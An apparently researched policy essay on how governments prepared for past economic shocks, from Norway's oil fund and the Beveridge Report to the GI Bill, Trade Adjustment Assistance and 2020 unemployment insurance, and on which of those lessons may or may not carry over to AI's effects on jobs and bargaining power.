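In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, firms and households depend on it, and "control has become costly and slow". For example, when scientists traced the smog in Los Angeles to car exhaust in the 1950s, the city had grown up around the car.

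Genus and Stirling point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that writers who cite the dilemma often neglect Collingridge's remedies. He advised societies to keep several technologies available, prefer many small installations to a few huge ones, and favour decisions they can later reverse, none of which requires an accurate forecast.

The dilemma also seems less severe than Collingridge feared. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that rich democracies controlled many risks well. Even a new kind of factory usually emits pollutants that chemists already understand. Nuclear power and aviation were harder to analyse, but their designers could build in several layers of protection, and a fairly small number of expert organisations ran the equipment. Control was most difficult when the harm depended on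 how people responded to a technology, or when the technology was a broad and loosely defined capability. A technology's effects on jobs and wealth depend heavily on how people respond, so they are probably among the most difficult to control.

But preparing for those effects does not always require knowing much about the technology. A government can insure workers against unemployment without predicting which machine will replace them. The dilemma is a bigger obstacle to rules about how to design machines.

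### Kingdon's policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon studied why some proposals become law while others wait for decades. His book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three largely independent "streams" in politics. Problems come to officials' attention, often through a crisis or a sudden change in a statistic. Experts develop policies, sometimes long before anyone wants them. Elections, interest groups and the public mood change what politicians will support. A reform has its best chance when all three streams come together in a policy window, which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe as often fleeting.

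If the chance to pass reforms in a crisis is brief, a government with a finished proposal has an advantage over one that starts drafting after the crisis begins. Wiltshire and Chang make this case for Australia in *AI is coming. Prepare for the worst*. But the American Social Security Act shows that a missing plan is not always the main obstacle. Roosevelt's committee drafted it in about six months, five years after the crash of 1929. For much of those five years, the president was Herbert Hoover, who opposed federal relief payments.

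*From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes several criticisms of Kingdon's theory of policy windows. Thomas Birkland found that whether a disaster opens a window depends on how clear its causes are and whether organised groups are ready to demand action. Other researchers distinguish a window for getting a proposal onto the agenda from a later one for passing it, since a veto or a split in the governing party can still defeat a popular idea. Critics also question whether anyone can test the theory, because it is easy to say after a reform has passed that a window must have been open. Paul Cairney and Nikolaos Zahariadis responded by proposing signs that researchers could measure beforehand, such as a proposal's cost and the strength of its opponents.

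Public attention may also create an opportunity to address only part of a problem. Signé cites research by Schiff, who found that social media discussion of AI's economic effects influenced what Congress paid attention to, while discussion of its ethics did not.

### Five kinds of preparation

| Kind | What a government prepares | Main case |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for a windfall | Limits on who may spend expected money, and how fast | Norway's oil fund |
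| Drafted plans | A detailed proposal that a later government can enact | The Beveridge Report |
| Programmes timed to a known shock | Benefits that start when an expected event happens | The GI Bill |
| Expert forecasts | A judgement of what is coming, with recommendations | The US automation commission |
| Administrative capacity | Staff, records and computers that can carry out new policies | US unemployment insurance |

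### Oil funds in Norway and Alaska

Norway announced the discovery of its first oil field, Ekofisk, in 1969, and production began two years later. Norges Bank Investment Management's *The history* lists the steps that followed. The finance ministry reported to parliament in 1974 on how the country should use the wealth. In 1983 a committee of experts proposed a fund that would save the revenue and spend only its real (after-inflation) return. Parliament passed a law creating the fund in 1990, and the ministry made the first deposit, about 2 billion kroner, in 1996. The fund stayed empty for six years because the government was running deficits after a banking crisis.

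Norway therefore set the rules before it had money to save, but 19 years after oil production began. In the 1970s its governments had borrowed against oil they had not yet sold. Norway could recover from this late start because the oil lasted for decades.

By the end of 2025 the fund held about 21,300 billion kroner, or 3.8 million for each resident, according to Norwegian Petroleum's *Management of revenues*. Net deposits account for about a quarter of this sum, and investment returns for nearly two-thirds. Since 2001 a rule has limited government spending from the fund, over time, to its expected real return, which was first estimated at 4% a year and is now estimated at 3%. At 3% the government can spend about 640 billion kroner a year, or 114,000 for each resident, and more in a slump. If the estimate is right, the fund will keep its value for later generations.

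Norwegian politicians generally agreed after 1969 that the country needed some way to manage its oil revenue, according to SDG16+, a policy website. The spending rule depends on that agreement, because a majority in parliament could abandon the rule.

Alaska relied more on law and direct payments. In 1969 the state sold drilling leases for $900 million, several times its annual budget, and spent the money within a few years. Many Alaskans regretted this. In 1976, a year before oil began to flow through the new pipeline, voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of oil royalties into a Permanent Fund. Politicians cannot spend the fund's capital without another amendment.

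Since 1982 Alaska has also paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from the fund's earnings, which gave voters a personal reason to defend the fund. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it could spend some of the earnings on public services, and 83% said no. But the constitution protects the fund's capital, not the dividend. After oil revenue fell, the governor cut the 2016 payment by about half, and the state's supreme court ruled that legislators could set the amount each year. Legislators have argued over the amount ever since, because dividends compete with schools for the same money.

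### The Beveridge Report

In 1941 the British government asked William Beveridge, an economist and former civil servant, to review the country's overlapping insurance schemes. His report of December 1942 went much further, proposing that everyone of working age pay into a single scheme covering unemployment, sickness and old age. It assumed that the government would also provide family allowances, a national health service and high employment. The public bought more than 600,000 copies of the report and its summary.

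Winston Churchill's wartime coalition was wary of the cost and would not commit to the whole plan. In February 1943, more than 100 members of parliament, most of them Labour, voted against the government over this. Labour won the 1945 election by a landslide. Parliament passed the main insurance and health laws in 1946, and both systems started on 5 July 1948, five and a half years after the report.

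These events fit Kingdon's theory well. The war had made people expect something better afterwards, Beveridge had supplied a plan, and the election gave power to a party that wanted it. But Beveridge was building on institutions that had existed for decades. The 1911 insurance law had also covered unemployment in some trades, so officials in 1946 already knew how to collect contributions and check claims.

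The new Labour government changed the plan where it was unpopular or incomplete. Beveridge had wanted to raise pensions to their full level over 20 years, so that people would pay in first, but Labour raised them at once. Benefits were too low for many people to live on. Beveridge had expected means-tested aid to shrink as insurance spread, but it grew.

Other rich countries were building similar programmes, so Britain would probably have extended its welfare state without Beveridge. His report seems to have had more influence on the timing and form of the system, especially the equal contributions and benefits for everyone.

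### The GI Bill

American officials knew during the Second World War that millions of soldiers would soon need work. They remembered 1932, when unemployed veterans of the previous war camped in Washington to demand early payment of a promised bonus and the army drove them out. Congress passed the Servicemen's Readjustment Act, or GI Bill, in June 1944, more than a year before the war ended. The American Legion, a veterans' organisation, had drafted much of it. A deadlocked committee almost blocked the bill, but the Legion found an absent congressman in Georgia and got him to Washington to vote.

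The GI Bill offered veterans $20 a week for up to a year while they looked for work, up to $500 a year for tuition, a living allowance while they studied, and government guarantees on loans for homes, farms and businesses. The US armed forces shrank from more than 12 million people in 1945 to fewer than 2 million by mid-1947.

The mass unemployment that many economists had predicted did not come. Veterans used less than a fifth of the money that Congress had set aside for the weekly payments. About 7.8 million of them took courses or job training instead, including 2.2 million at colleges, far more than most educators had expected. The programme worked despite the wrong forecast because veterans could choose the benefit that suited them. It was also easy to check who qualified, since discharge papers proved a person's service.

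The number of students overstates what the act achieved, because many of these men would have gone to college anyway if the war had not interrupted them. The benefits were also unequal in practice. The economists Sarah Turner and John Bound found that military service and the GI Bill together raised education substantially among white men and among Black men born outside the South, but hardly raised it among those born in the South. Southern colleges were segregated, and the few that admitted Black students had too few places.

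### The automation commission

American unemployment reached 7.1% in May 1961, and many people blamed automation. Congress responded in August 1964 by creating a commission to forecast the effects of technology over the next ten years and recommend what to do. Its 14 members included the economist Robert Solow, the car workers' union leader Walter Reuther and, from 1965, the head of IBM, Thomas Watson Jr. Watson dissociated himself from any recommendation involving computers, because IBM sold them.

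*Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the report of the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, found that output per hour had grown by 3.2% a year since 1947, compared with 2% in the four decades before. The commission saw no evidence that technology would advance faster than growing demand could offset, as long as the government managed taxes and spending well. In its view, machines determined which workers lost their jobs, while overall economic growth determined how many people were unemployed and for how long.

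They nevertheless recommended a great deal of help for the workers who would lose out:

- a guaranteed minimum income for families
- public jobs for people who could not find other work
- 14 years of free education
- a national computer system to match workers with vacancies
- permanent help for families who needed to leave declining areas
- federal control of the employment offices that the states ran

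By the time the report came out in February 1966, unemployment had fallen to 3.8% (Conversable Economist, 2014). Tax cuts had increased demand, and the Vietnam War was increasing it further. The commission said its advice still stood, but the problem that had led Congress to ask for it had almost disappeared. According to an article republished by Bunk, the proposals were eventually shelved amid economic shifts and political caution.

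Some of the ideas reappeared in other forms. A second presidential commission proposed a minimum income for all poor families in 1969. President Nixon's more limited version passed the House in 1970 but failed in the Senate. In 1972 Congress guaranteed a small income to people who were old, blind or disabled. The earlier report may have helped make such ideas respectable, but other economists, including Milton Friedman, had been promoting them independently.

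The commission correctly forecast that automation would not cause mass unemployment in that decade, but a review in The New York Review of Books in December 1966 questioned its reasoning. The number of American horses had grown steadily to some 20 million by about 1910. A commission on horses in 1907 could have seen a few cars and still predicted more farm work for horses, because nobody was yet using tractors. Past employment trends could not show what would happen once a machine could do the whole job. The reviewer thought people would be in a better position than horses because they could vote for a different distribution of income, but complained that the commission had avoided this subject to keep its members in agreement.

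### Unemployment insurance in 2020

When the pandemic began in 2020, the state unemployment schemes that grew out of the Social Security Act were more than 80 years old. In one week that March, more than 3 million people applied for benefits, over four times the previous record, and nearly 7 million applied the week after.

Reuters' *Aging tech means raises for some Americans who lose jobs* (2020) reported that more than half the states still used mainframes running COBOL, a programming language from 1959. Congress wanted to replace people's full wages for a few months, but many of these systems could not calculate a different supplement for each worker, so Congress added a flat $600 a week to everyone's benefit. In the Senate, 47 Republicans voted to limit benefits to a person's previous earnings. According to the Senate Republican Policy Committee's *Helping Unemployed Americans* (2020),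 states said that limit would take six to eight months to set up, which was longer than the four months the supplement lasted.

Congress had chosen $600 because that amount plus the average state benefit would equal the average wage. But most people who lost their jobs had earned less than the average. *US Unemployment Insurance Replacement Rates During the Pandemic* (Ganong, Noel and Vavra, 2020) calculated that 76% of those eligible for regular benefits could receive more than they had earned at work, and that the typical worker's benefit was 145% of the lost wage. The table applies the rules in Nevada, which normally paid 52% of earnings, with a maximum benefit of $469 a week.

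| Weekly wage before layoff | Normal benefit | Benefit with the supplement | Share of lost wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $260 | $860 | 172% |
| $902 | $469 | $1,069 | 119% |
| $1,500 | $469 | $1,069 | 71% |

The flat payment was unfair to low-paid people who kept working, such as shop assistants and cleaners, but it may not have done much economic harm. Early studies that Ganong and colleagues cite found no sign that it reduced total employment, perhaps because it was temporary and few employers were hiring. Others found that it helped families buy necessities and supported spending across the economy.

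Old systems also delayed benefits. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Administrative Failures Plague State Unemployment Insurance Programs* describes underfunded offices that left many people waiting for payments. Congress had tried to encourage firms to cut workers' hours instead of dismissing them, with benefits replacing part of the lost pay. The Los Angeles Times (2020) reported that few firms did so at first, partly because of the backlog of claims and partly because they did not understand the offer.

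Limited administrative capacity changed both the policy and its delivery. States had trouble even in 2009, when Congress added just $25 a week to unemployment benefits and many of them had to set up separate payment systems. An expert told Reuters that states had probably kept that code and could reuse it for the $600 weekly supplement in 2020. If so, the most useful preparation for 2020 was software left over from an earlier emergency. But without the state offices, Congress could not have identified most of the people who had just lost their jobs.

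### Trade Adjustment Assistance

In the early 1960s President Kennedy wanted to cut tariffs and expected some American workers to lose their jobs to imports. The Trade Expansion Act of 1962 promised them up to 75% of their old wage for a year, counting unemployment insurance, along with free training and help with moving. According to *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026), the government approved none of the 26 applications that workers and firms filed in the first six years or so, and it made its first approvals in November 1969.

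To receive aid, workers had to show that a trade agreement had increased imports, and that those imports were the major cause of their job loss. Congress had tightened the wording while negotiating the bill, and the commission that judged the claims interpreted it even more strictly. Leibenluft also blames neglect by the White House. *Costs and Benefits of Trade Adjustment Assistance* (Aho and Bayard, 1984) explains that the programme was part of a package to win unions' support for trade negotiations. Once Congress had passed the act, the programme had served that one purpose, and the politicians who had promised the aid had less reason to make sure it worked.

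Its later history was unstable. Congress relaxed the rules in 1974, and the government certified 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981. Under President Reagan the approval rate fell from 81% in 1980 to below 15% in the next two years. The programme covered no service workers until 2009. Congress let it lapse in 2022.

Economists long thought that the programme hardly helped even the people it reached. A 2012 evaluation by the research firm Mathematica compared participants with other unemployed workers and estimated a net cost to society of $53,802 per participant. But the evaluation followed both groups for only four years, which included the Great Recession, and the participants may have had worse prospects than the other workers to begin with.

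In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, the economist Benjamin Hyman found a better comparison. The government assigned applications to investigators roughly at random, and some investigators approved many more than others. Suppose a lenient investigator approves 80% of applications and a strict one 50%. If the lenient investigator's applicants later earn $15,000 more on average, the extra 30% who got help probably account for the difference, which would mean they gained an average of $50,000 each.

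Hyman found a gain of that size over ten years, using census records on 300,000 workers. The estimate covers everyone whose application succeeded, whether or not they took the training. By the tenth year, successful applicants no longer earned more than similar workers whose applications had failed. Hyman's evidence suggests that the training, rather than the extra unemployment benefits, produced the longer-lasting part of the gain. According to Leibenluft, the gains faded only in states where training courses were short.

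The programme's main failure was that it reached too few people. Imports from China eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs in the early and mid-2000s. Between 2004 and 2006 the programme covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training. The low coverage probably lost the governing party votes. In research that Leibenluft describes, Yotam Margalit found that voters in the 2004 election punished the governing party for job losses caused by foreign competition, and punished it more where the government had refused a larger share of applications.

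### What the successful cases had in common

The programmes that lasted and reached most of the people they were meant for had clearly defined beneficiaries, secure funding, an existing agency to deliver them, and political support that outlasted their designers.

| Case | Clear beneficiaries | Secure money | Able agency | Lasting support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway's fund | Yes, all residents, now and in future | Yes, oil revenue | Yes | Yes |
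| Alaska's fund | Yes, all residents | Yes, oil royalties | Yes | Yes for the fund, less for the dividend |
| Beveridge Report | Yes, nearly everyone | Mostly, contributions and taxes | Yes | Yes, under both main parties |
| GI Bill | Yes, veterans | Yes, federal budget | Mostly | Yes |
| Automation commission | No | No | No | No |
| Unemployment insurance, 2020 | Mostly | Yes, but only for some months | Partly | No, for the supplement |
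| Trade Adjustment Assistance | No, workers had to prove the cause | No | Partly | No |

A veteran needed only a discharge paper to qualify for the GI Bill, while a laid-off steelworker applying for Trade Adjustment Assistance needed evidence about tariffs, imports and the employer's sales. Both programmes aimed to help people return to ordinary work, but only the GI Bill had a large organisation that would fight for its members. American unions called trade assistance "burial insurance", and unions usually put more effort into protecting the jobs that remain than into helping people who have already lost theirs.

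Lasting support is the hardest of these advantages to arrange beforehand. Even England's Old Poor Law, which had existed for more than two centuries, lost much of its generosity within four years of the Swing riots.

These judgements come from a few cases seen in hindsight, and the four advantages are not independent. A programme that pays many people is likely to win lasting support, which helps keep its money secure. Luck also mattered, since Norway's oil prices might have collapsed for good and Labour might have lost in 1945.

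### Forgotten plans and missing comparisons

Famous cases are a biased sample of government preparations. Officials draft many plans for events that never happen, or that happen while someone else is in power, and historians seldom write about those plans. This probably makes preparation look more successful than it is. But a measure that prevents a crisis may also attract little notice, which makes preparation look less successful.

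Some well-prepared plans failed. Chad passed a law in 1999 to save a tenth of its direct oil revenue for future generations and spend most of the rest on services such as health and schools. The World Bank had demanded the law in return for helping to pay for a pipeline. Oil began to flow in 2003, and by early 2006 the government had abolished the savings fund and allowed itself to spend more on security. Like Norway, Chad had its rules in place before most of the money arrived, but the main pressure to keep them came from a foreign lender.

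Governments have also succeeded with very little preparation. In the spring of 1933 Roosevelt created the Civilian Conservation Corps, which employed young men in forests and parks, and by July it had enrolled about a quarter of a million. There was no detailed plan, but the army already knew how to house and feed large numbers of men. As in 2020, the abilities of an existing organisation mattered more than whether anyone had foreseen the emergency.

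Nobody can observe what would have happened without a particular preparation. Aho and Bayard write that it is impossible to know whether Congress would have approved the trade negotiations without aid for workers. Norway might have saved its oil money in some other way, and Britain might have built a similar welfare state a few years later. Hyman could estimate the effects of trade assistance because officials approved it for some workers and denied it to similar ones, but no such comparison exists for Norway's oil savings or the Beveridge Report.

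## Which lessons from history may not hold for AI

In these past transitions, machines took decades to spread, governments and employers needed most people's labour, and workers who lost one kind of work could usually find another, though often at lower pay. AI may change all three conditions, in which case some lessons from steam, electricity and robots would no longer hold and others would matter more.

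### How fast AI is spreading

People adopted generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, faster than they had adopted personal computers or the internet, according to survey research by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming (reported in the Harvard Gazette, 2024). The table adds older technologies and a US Census Bureau survey of firms, which Alex Tabarrok summarises in *AI and Employment* (2026).

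| Technology | Measure | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Steam | Spread through British textiles and railways | About 25 years (1825–1850) |
| Electricity | From under 10% to just over 50% of the power in American factories | 19 years (1900–1919) |
| Personal computer | 20% of the public using it | 3 years |
| Internet | 20% of the public using it | 2 years |
| Generative AI | Nearly 40% of American adults under 65 had used it | Under 2 years (November 2022 to August 2024) |
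| AI in firms | From 3.7% to about 10% of American firms using it to produce goods or services | About 2 years (2023–2025) |

These measures are not equivalent, because anyone who had once asked a chatbot a question counts as a user of generative AI, while the electricity figures measure the share of factory power that was electric. AI also reached people through phones and computers they already owned.

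If AI kept spreading among firms along an S-shaped curve at the pace of those two years, it would go from 10% to 50% of firms in about four and a half years. Electricity took 19 years to go from 10% to 50% of factory power. But a firm can use AI and still do most of its work in the old way. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that 69% of firms used AI, but that the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

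AI use has kept growing. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that 62% of Americans surveyed in May 2026 used generative AI, and about a quarter of those users, or roughly 15% of all respondents, used it daily. Large firms are more likely to use AI than small ones. Census figures charted in Simon Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) show that in October 2026, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees had used AI for some business function in the previous two weeks, compared with 23.8% of firms with 20 to 49 employees.

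### The case for decades

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. It divides the path from a discovery to its social effects into stages, each with its own speed limit:

1. **Invention:** researchers develop new methods, such as large language models.
2. **Innovation:** companies turn the methods into products.
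3. **Adoption:** people and firms decide to use the products and learn how.
4. **Diffusion:** organisations and laws change so that the technology can spread through the economy.

Better AI models do not remove the limits on the later stages. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor note that air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. They also warn that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day.

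That last example also shows that a barrier can fall quickly. Use of the thinking models rose dramatically once OpenAI made ChatGPT choose between models automatically. A software company would find many barriers in hospitals, courts and power grids much harder to remove.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject technological determinism partly because they see many stages at which people can influence the result. If they are right, governments can let AI's abilities grow quickly and still have time to shape how people use it.

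The political scientist Jeffrey Ding offers historical evidence that the later stages matter most. In a 2022 Stanford HAI interview, *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race*, he argues that the countries that gain most from a general-purpose technology are those that spread it through many industries, whether or not they invented it. Between 1870 and 1914, Britain, France and Germany all had more advanced science than the United States and made sophisticated machine tools, but American manufacturers used such tools in more industries.

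Ding attributes this to skills and institutions. Britain trained too few mechanical engineers, and German engineers had weak links to industry. The Morrill Act of 1862 helped American states found universities that taught practical subjects, and within a few decades the number of universities grew from fewer than 20 to more than a hundred. American firms also agreed on technical standards sooner than German ones. The United States had other advantages, including a huge domestic market, so the comparison does not show how much the universities contributed.

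Ding suggested that AI, like earlier general-purpose technologies, might take about four decades to raise national productivity noticeably. If those decades began with the advances of the 2010s, the gains would appear in the 2050s. But unlike a machine tool, AI can do some of the engineering needed to install it. A small firm that could never have hired a team of programmers can now have an AI model write software to connect its systems. If a shortage of engineers was the main reason earlier technologies spread slowly, AI could spread much faster than Ding's history implies.

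### The case for years

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he writes that earlier that year he would have said this would take most of a decade. He changed his mind after watching AI's progress in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics, and considering what that progress implied for AI research.

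His forecast depends on a feedback loop in which each AI system helps researchers build a better one, so that years of progress might fit into months even without more computer chips. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It made the estimate using ratings from its own models.

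Narayanan replied that handing tasks to AI does not necessarily speed up the whole process. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers and release products only moderately faster, and the benefits to users are unclear. He expects people to keep the work that holds a project together but is hard to specify as a task. He accepts in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that his framework might stop working after a "discontinuity", such as AI that improves itself without people.

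In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI researchers were nowhere close to such a loop. Anthropic's figures make that judgement harder to defend, but they don't show how fast AI would spread afterwards. That depends largely on whether established organisations have to change or new ones can replace them. An established hospital or bank must retrain its staff and satisfy its regulators. A new company could start with AI doing nearly everything, much as new factories could put a motor on every machine without tearing out old shafts and belts. If such companies can undercut established ones, the competitive pressure Dafoe describes would push the established ones to adopt AI without anyone having to persuade them. That seems plausible in software and advertising, but much less so where the law requires a licensed person or the work needs buildings and machinery.

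Forecasters disagree about timing. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, one of the Mechanize founders who wrote that AI's future is already written, gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. Someone can therefore believe that full automation is inevitable and still expect it to take another 14 years. Erdil put the chance of a runaway feedback loop in AI software in the next three years at 10 to 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put it above 50%.

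Past institutions give a rough idea of whether that is enough time. British factory inspection, German accident insurance, American railway regulation and Social Security arrived between 8 and 34 years after the technology they responded to came into widespread use. If AI came into widespread use in 2024, Erdil's date leaves 16 years, about as long as Social Security took. Patel's date leaves six years, which is less than any of the four took.

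Governments could still learn from early harm and correct their mistakes on the longer timetable, but on the shorter one they would have to rely on whatever agencies, records and laws they already had when the disruption came. The lesson of 2020, when American states could pay only the benefits that their old computers could calculate, therefore matters more if change is fast. Norway's example is less reassuring in that case, because Norway had enough time to set up its oil fund late and still succeed.

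### Whether AI can speed up government

Governments can use AI too. Jason Furman, a former chairman of the US Council of Economic Advisers, estimated that a team of about 10 people using AI could do much of the council's analytical work, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

Faster analysis would have shortened few of the past delays, because drafting the law was rarely the main cause. Reformers lacked enough political support for decades before the Social Security Act was drafted, and an AI that could draft it in a day would have saved about six months.

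AI could help more once a law has passed. It is now good at writing and testing the kind of code that delayed American states in 2020. Software could also improve monitoring by comparing every large employer's payroll, tax and safety records each week. An agency would still need the legal power to act on the results, which the Interstate Commerce Commission lacked at first.

Companies that oppose a rule have the same tools. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in competitive fields such as law, AI often makes both sides more productive without benefiting society much. If a company can produce a thousand pages of objections at almost no cost, officials and judges may need AI just to keep up.

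Officials also need to know what AI can do. Nagar and Eaves (2026), in *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, warn that the technical information reaching many governments is months or years out of date. They recommend posting staff near the leading companies, as Britain's AI Security Institute has done, or experimenting inside government, as France has. They also want governments to collect data on how people use AI and to plan for both fast and slow change. These measures could keep a government that is willing to act from relying on outdated information, but they would not create political will.

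### Whether people keep their bargaining power

Two works from 2025 raise a deeper doubt about whether the historical cases apply to AI. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that economies and states have served people partly because they could not run without them. If AI replaces people in more and more roles, that need could fade without any sudden break or seizure of power. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI to oil. A government funded by oil has less reason to educate its people or listen to them, and Drago and Laine fear that powerful people who live on AI's output would have even less.

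The argument has four premises:

1. Rulers and owners made many past concessions partly because they needed ordinary people as workers, soldiers and taxpayers.
2. AI may reduce all of these needs, by doing the work, operating weapons and moving most income from wages to profits.
3. Strikes, refusal to fight and resistance to taxes would then put less pressure on them.
4. No other kind of pressure would be strong enough to replace what people had lost.

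If all four hold, AI could make people poorer relative to its owners while weakening their main means of changing that. *Water Above the Ocean* reaches a similar view from technological determinism, the idea that the way a society produces things largely shapes its politics. The essay therefore expresses doubt that people whose work has no economic value could rely on "the kindness of rulers".

**Demand for people's labour has not been enough to guarantee them power.** Nagar and Eaves retell an example from Acemoglu and Robinson's *Why Nations Fail*. The Black Death killed 30 to 50% of Europeans in the fourteenth century and made labour scarce across the continent. In western Europe, peasants gained power and feudalism weakened. In eastern Europe, lords held down peasants' pay and serfdom grew stronger. Between about 1890 and 1908, southern American states took the vote away from most Black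 men, although cotton growers depended on their labour.

People have also won concessions when employers hardly needed their labour. In 1830, English farm labourers had little winter work to withhold, but they could burn hayricks. According to the theory that rulers concede when they fear revolt, concessions depend on people's ability to cause trouble. AI could weaken that ability too if it made surveillance and policing cheap, and this may be a more serious danger than losing the power to strike.

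**The second premise is still a forecast.** Taxes on personal incomes and payrolls provide about four-fifths of the US government's revenue, so it has a strong interest in people having jobs. If profits from AI replaced wages as the main source of tax, the government would depend instead on a few companies, which could bargain hard over their taxes or threaten to move.

**The main objection to the fourth premise is that people can vote.** British workers had to win the vote while industrialisation was under way, but citizens of today's democracies already have it. Politicians would still need their votes even if nobody needed their labour. *Gradual Disempowerment* anticipates this objection and argues that elections could continue while people gradually lost real influence, because the state would depend less on their cooperation.

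Pensioners show that a group can have great political power without working. Social Security accounts for about a fifth of American federal spending, and politicians of both parties are afraid to cut it. The political scientist Andrea Campbell argued in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that the programme helped make older Americans so active in politics by giving them income, free time and a shared interest to defend. But pensioners have advantages that displaced workers might lack. Most paid into the system for decades, and nearly everyone who pays for it now expects to grow old. The poor had no such protection in 1834, when voters with property decided that relief cost too much.

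**Oil's effect on democracy may depend on who keeps the profits.** In 2001 Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those relying on oil exports tended to be less democratic. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked countries over much longer periods and found that growing dependence on oil did not generally make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross argued in 2014 that both results could be right, because foreign companies kept much of the profit before the 1970s, and oil money helped dictators stay in power once governments had taken over the industry.

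Most of this research concerns whether dictatorships become democratic, and today's leading AI countries include both kinds of government. Norway, Britain and Canada stayed democratic after finding oil, but Venezuela, a democracy from 1958, became authoritarian in this century. The rulers of Kuwait and Qatar share a good deal of oil wealth with their citizens, but not with the foreign workers who make up most of the population. All of these countries still needed human labour, so they are a milder case than the one AI might create.

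Existing institutions will probably still influence who gets the gains from AI, as they did with past windfalls. It is much less certain that harm will again produce a movement strong enough to force reform, as it did in the age of factories. If people's bargaining power declines as AI improves, they will find it easier to secure a share of the gains early, while employers and governments still need them.

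### What has happened to jobs so far

By late 2026, researchers had found that AI was probably making it harder for some young people to start a career, but they had not found that it reduced employment overall.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. It found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other occupations, after adjusting for changes that affected each firm as a whole. Experienced workers' employment held steady. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI does the work itself instead of assisting people, as one would expect if AI had caused them.

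Two later studies had similar findings. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) found that since late 2022 unemployment had risen more in occupations exposed to AI, especially among the young. People in these occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but were not losing jobs any faster. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among graduates from the most exposed subjects. Their earnings fell by 13%, partly because they took jobs in lower-paying industries.

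Other researchers found little or no effect on employment. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used American household surveys from June, July and August 2026 and found that unemployment among recent graduates had not risen significantly compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. This held even when they counted people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. Yale's Budget Lab also found no clear link between AI and employment in October, according to EconoTimes.

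Firms also report few effects. In the Census survey for the winter of 2025–26, 95.7% of firms said AI had not changed their employment in the previous six months, while 2.3% said AI had increased it and 2.0% said AI had reduced it. Nine in ten executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed saw no effect on employment or productivity over three years.

These results conflict less than they seem to. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop has lost income but is not unemployed. The Census survey counts firms, so one large company that stops hiring hundreds of graduates has the same weight as a bakery. A concentrated loss can also be hard to see in national totals. If young workers in exposed occupations made up 2% of the workforce, a 16% fall in their employment would reduce total employment by only about 0.3%.

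Whether AI caused the losses is less certain. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies had overhired during the pandemic. Comparing workers within the same firm removes some of these influences, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found similar results when they excluded technology firms or jobs that people can do from home. But Fairlie and Wu found some sign that graduate unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations suited to remote work, so remote work may be a competing explanation.

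German factories also adjusted to robots by slowing their hiring. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, suggest that AI may be affecting the wider American labour market in the same way. If so, a government that waits for mass layoffs may notice the problem late. The Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026) found that the long-term unemployment rate had been stable since August 2025, but graduates were losing some of their usual advantage in avoiding long spells without work.

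### Whether new tasks will last

In earlier transitions, new tasks for people made up for much of the work that machines took over. AI could break this pattern by learning the new tasks soon after they appear.

How much work people keep depends on how long they keep each new task. Suppose that each year, new tasks making up 2% of all work replace old ones, and people do each new task until a machine can do it. If that takes 30 years, people will eventually do 60% of the work. If it takes three years, they will do only 6%, even though new tasks appear at the same rate. A two-year retraining course also becomes a poor investment if the job it leads to lasts three years instead of 30.

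People might keep some tasks that AI could do. Customers may want a human nurse or teacher, and computing power may be too scarce to use on everything. Narayanan expects jobs to change radically without disappearing, with people supplying judgement and control. Software engineers' experience so far supports him, but AI has been able to write most of the code for only a year or two.

### What economists expect

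Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% over the next three years and cut employment by 0.7%. Employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%, and both groups' forecasts fell far short of a transformation.

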